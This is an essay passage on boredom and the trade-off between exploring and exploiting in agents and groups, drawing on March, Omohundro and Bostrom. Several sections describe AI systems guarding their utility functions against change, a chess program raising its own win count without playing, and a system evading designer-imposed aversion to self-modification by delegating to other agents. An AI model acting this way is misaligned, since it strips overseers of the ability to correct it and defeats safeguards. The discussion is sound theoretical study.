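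A later commenter on the post separated the feeling from the value in another way, by distinguishing what people want, like and approve of. At present, boredom makes people like and want a repeated activity less, which pushes them toward new experiences that they also approve of. The commenter suggested strengthening the influence of approval, so that people could feel wonderful all the time and still take up difficult new projects. This resembles Pearce's proposal to raise the hedonic baseline, except that considered judgment would motivate people instead of differences in pleasure.

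### When more searching stops paying

A simple model shows when Yudkowsky's pattern of early search followed by repetition is best. Suppose an agent spends each period either working or searching for a better method. It starts with no method at all, and each period of search closes a tenth of the gap between its present output and the best possible output. If it lives for T periods and spends the first s of them searching, it produces

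total output = (T − s) × (1 − 0.9^s)

where 1 is the best possible output for one period.

| Length of life, in periods | Best number of periods to search | Share of life spent searching | Output, compared with working at the best rate throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 21% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 44 | 4.4% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 66 | 0.7% | 99% |

An agent with a longer life should search for longer but spend a much smaller share of its life searching. An agent that lives for 10,000 periods should repeat the same method for more than 99 percent of them, as the paperclip machine does.

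Yudkowsky wonders whether people tolerate repetition better as they age because they have less time left to use new discoveries. The model partly supports this idea. One commenter on the post thought that boredom lessens with age as people pursue fewer goals, but another, in their sixties, found repetition harder to bear than before.

The result depends on diminishing returns and a stable world. If each discovery opens up a new field, the gap doesn't shrink by a fixed proportion, and the agent may have reason to search for much longer. It may also have to search for a long time if experiments are slow. If the environment changes so much every 100 periods that the agent has to start again, it repeatedly faces the conditions in the first row and should spend 21 percent of its life searching, however long it lives.

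### Rivals

Rivals can cause this kind of change. As rabbits become better at escaping, a hunting method that worked for one generation of foxes may fail for the next. An agent that stopped searching for new methods would give its rivals time to learn how to beat it.

This doesn't guarantee that search continues forever. In rock, paper, scissors, an opponent can learn to beat someone who always plays rock. But no opponent can gain an advantage over a player who picks each move at random with equal probability, so that player has nothing more to learn about defending themselves. In many games, mediocre players can succeed with a variety of styles, while players close to perfection have few good strategies left. Competition between agents that had mastered their world could therefore be very repetitive.

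Competition also affects how much risk is worth taking. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organizational theorist James March considers contests in which a competitor's rank matters more than its average result. Suppose cautious firms' results average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, while an exploring firm's results average 95 with a standard deviation of 20. The explorer beats a single cautious firm about 41 percent of the time. Against 99 cautious firms, it comes first about 7 percent of the time, compared with slightly less than 1 percent for each of the others.

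Exploring is therefore a poor choice for a firm that only needs to beat one neighbor, but a good one when many firms compete and only the best survives. The explorer in this example benefits because its results vary more, even if it learns nothing from its failures.

### Leaving the search to specialists

Even where search always remains useful, most agents might not need to do any. In a honeybee colony, scouts look for new patches of flowers, and other foragers follow the dances of returning bees. Similarly, companies pay research departments to find new methods for the rest of the staff to use.

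The earlier model shows how much a group can gain from this. Suppose 100 agents live for 100 periods each. If each searches alone for 21 periods, the group produces 70 percent of what it could produce by working at the best rate throughout. If instead three agents search full-time while the other 97 never explore, and the three share every discovery immediately and never duplicate one another's work, the group produces about 93 percent.

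A group still has to prevent its members from becoming too similar. In one of March's simulations, an organization has an official set of beliefs that its members gradually adopt, and it learns from members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. When members adopted the official beliefs slowly, the organization ended up knowing more, because members stayed different long enough for it to learn from them. In a changing environment, replacing some members also helped. Newcomers typically knew less than the people they replaced, but they were more likely to know something the organization didn't.

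A group doesn't need boredom to maintain variety or to search, because it can hire newcomers and assign searching to specialists. Those specialists still need some way to recognize that a line of research is exhausted, so boredom as behavior remains useful to them.

The arrangement also depends on others supporting the searchers. The three searchers in the example produce nothing, so if agents had to live on their own output, the searchers would disappear and the whole group would suffer. Worker bees can scout because they feed a colony of close relatives, and researchers can explore because they receive a salary. Where agents can copy discoveries without supporting the search, competition may leave too little exploration.

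### Would an agent delete its love of novelty?

An agent that values novelty for its own sake has a reason to keep that value even if seeking novelty is inefficient. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that self-improving systems will try to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how desirable it is. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk about the paper, Omohundro (2009) explains that such a system would usually protect its utility function from change because it judges any proposed change by its present goals, and a future in which it pursues something else is usually worse by those goals.

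Suppose an agent considers deleting its love of novelty to produce more. Afterwards it would be content to repeat one activity forever. But when it decides, it still wants new experiences, so it would see that future as a loss. An agent that used boredom only as a means to some other goal would replace it as soon as it found a better way to explore.

Omohundro lists three exceptions to this rule. An agent's goal might refer to its own stored utility function, so that changing the function would achieve the goal. Storing the function might take so many resources that the agent would benefit from deleting parts it never expected to use. And an agent might change its values because others can see them, for instance by adding a desire for revenge to deter attackers. He credits this last case to Carl Shulman.

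We can apply Shulman's idea to boredom. Suppose customers will sign a very long contract only with an agent that can prove it will never tire of the work. An agent that loves novelty might make a copy of itself that doesn't and give it the job, if the payment would buy the original more new experiences than it would otherwise have.

Omohundro also argues that rivals punish inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever and end up no better off. A bored agent can look inconsistent in the same way, because it prefers strawberries to oranges one day and oranges to strawberries the next. But as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested, we could attach value to the whole week's menu instead of to each fruit. An agent that prefers a varied week to a uniform one is consistent.

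Rivals could still exploit an agent that didn't foresee its own changes of mind. If it sold its boat for 50 whenever it got bored of sailing and bought it back for 100 when its interest returned, it would lose 50 each time. An agent that expected its interest to return would rent the boat out instead. Competition therefore gives agents a reason to get rid of shortsighted boredom but not of a stable preference for variety.

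### What the preference costs

A consistent preference for novelty can still be expensive. Suppose two agents reinvest everything they earn and grow by 2 percent per period. One of them then starts to spend 1 percent of its earnings on new experiences that bring no further benefit, so its growth falls to 1.98 percent. After n periods, its size relative to the other agent is

(1.0198 / 1.02)^n

| Periods | Size relative to the rival |
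|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82% |
| 5,000 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 14% |
| 20,000 | 2% |

The agent that loves novelty keeps growing, but if influence depends on relative size, it loses most of its influence because of a difference too small for most people to notice.

This example assumes that growth never runs into a limit. At 2 percent per period, anything multiplies by about 10^86 over 10,000 periods, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so growth would have to stop or slow down much earlier. If it stopped after 1,000 periods and each agent kept what it had, the novelty-loving agent would still be 82 percent as large as its rival, and could then spend its resources however it liked.

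The outcome therefore depends on whether agents can take resources from one another after growth ends. If they can, a slightly more efficient agent may keep gaining at another's expense. Secure property rights or an enforceable agreement would prevent this. Either would also help before growth ends, as long as a rival couldn't override it just by being larger.

An agent that valued new experiences equally whenever they occurred could also postpone them, reinvesting everything now and exploring for pleasure once its position was secure. Until then it would behave exactly like its rival, so selection would not favor either one. The value would survive, but the agent might not act on it for a very long time, or ever if competition never ended.

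A love of novelty is less of a disadvantage if it also leads to useful discoveries. However, a well-designed rival would explore too, until further exploration was no longer worthwhile. The disadvantage comes from exploring beyond that point and from seeking novelty that teaches nothing useful.

### Losing what people value

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom argues that people shouldn't assume evolution leads toward things they value. Humor, play, art and conversation may have spread partly because they advertised the abilities of those who took part. If future agents can inspect one another's abilities directly, they may have no need to spend time and effort on these displays. The most successful way of life might then be "work of a drab and repetitive nature" that slightly improves some measure of output.

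On Hanson's view that novelty signals status, the taste for novelty is vulnerable in the same way. If people buy a new car every year to show that they can afford it, a cheaper proof of wealth would remove that reason. But if they enjoy new things for their own sake, they would keep buying them even after the display became pointless, and growth would be slower as a result.

In another of Bostrom's scenarios, human minds running on computers gradually replace their own mental functions with standard modules that do the same work more efficiently. The resulting minds may not be conscious. They could lose boredom early, because a mind that bought an excellent search module would no longer need an unpleasant feeling to signal when to explore, and deleting the feeling would save some computation. Each replacement could look reasonable even if nobody would have chosen the final result.

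Bostrom proposes coordination as the solution. He suggests that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, could reliably control this kind of evolution. It might be a democratic world government, for example, and it could tax the most competitive ways of life or protect others. It would need a great deal of power to do this, and a singleton with bad values could do more lasting damage than competition.

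### Keeping a signal that is hard to override

An efficient agent might also keep boredom, or something like it, to protect against its own mistakes. When an agent decides whether to keep searching, it usually relies on the same beliefs that led it to its current method. If those beliefs are wrong, its estimate of the value of searching may be wrong too.

Suppose an agent can give up 5 units of reward to check whether its current method is the best one. If it isn't, the check will reveal this and save the agent 300 units over the rest of its life. The agent believes it has only a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, so it values the check at 0.3 units and skips it. But agents like this one are wrong 5 percent of the time, which makes the check worth 15 units. A signal that forced the agent to check would make it better off on average, although the agent would object every time.

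The boredom signal has to be hard to turn off, because an overconfident agent would otherwise turn it off when it was most needed. An agent might also silence the feeling instead of dealing with its cause. Omohundro describes a similar danger in a chess program whose goal is to increase an internal count of the games it has won. The program can change the count without playing chess. An agent whose goal was to keep its boredom reading low could likewise change the reading.

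But he also explains in his talk why such a signal might not last. He considers designers who try to stop a system from modifying itself by making it feel revulsion at the thought. If modification would serve its goals, he argues, the system will treat the revulsion as an obstacle, and it could get around it by building other agents to do the work or by running modified programs on top of its original code. An agent that saw boredom only as interference could similarly pass repetitive tasks to helpers that never got bored.

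A signal like boredom is more likely to survive if the agent understands why it is useful. People sometimes put savings in an account that penalizes early withdrawals because they don't trust their later judgment. An agent that knew its record of overconfidence might accept forced checks for the same reason. The checks would then not need to be unpleasant, so a timer or an independent auditor might work as well as boredom.

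### Boredom when nothing needs doing

In the more recent *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) sets competition aside and imagines that people develop superintelligent machines safely and govern them well, which makes human labor obsolete. He calls this condition "post-instrumentality" because nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. According to an announcement of the book, *Nick Bostrom's new book Deep Utopia is out today*, human nature would also become "entirely malleable" once technology had advanced as far as it could.

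Human boredom would lose its practical role in such a world. A person who discovered a better method would have no reason to use it, since machines would already do everything better. People could also remove the unpleasant feeling of boredom if they wished. Their only reason to look for anything new would be that they valued novelty for its own sake, and they would have to decide whether to keep that value, since they could change it too.

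Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, a review of Bostrom's book, lists several ways he suggests people might find meaning, including honoring traditions and increasing the amount of "interestingness" in the universe. Someone who cared about interestingness would have a reason to avoid repeating one perfect day forever, even if they could enjoy every repetition as much as the first.

Arena Magazine objects that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare in his utopia. It calls a future in which humans rule while keeping their ancient biology and desires a fantasy. This matters for boredom because people could keep a useless love of novelty only if more efficient agents left them the resources to indulge it. Bostrom assumes good government from the start, so his utopia doesn't show how people would secure those resources.
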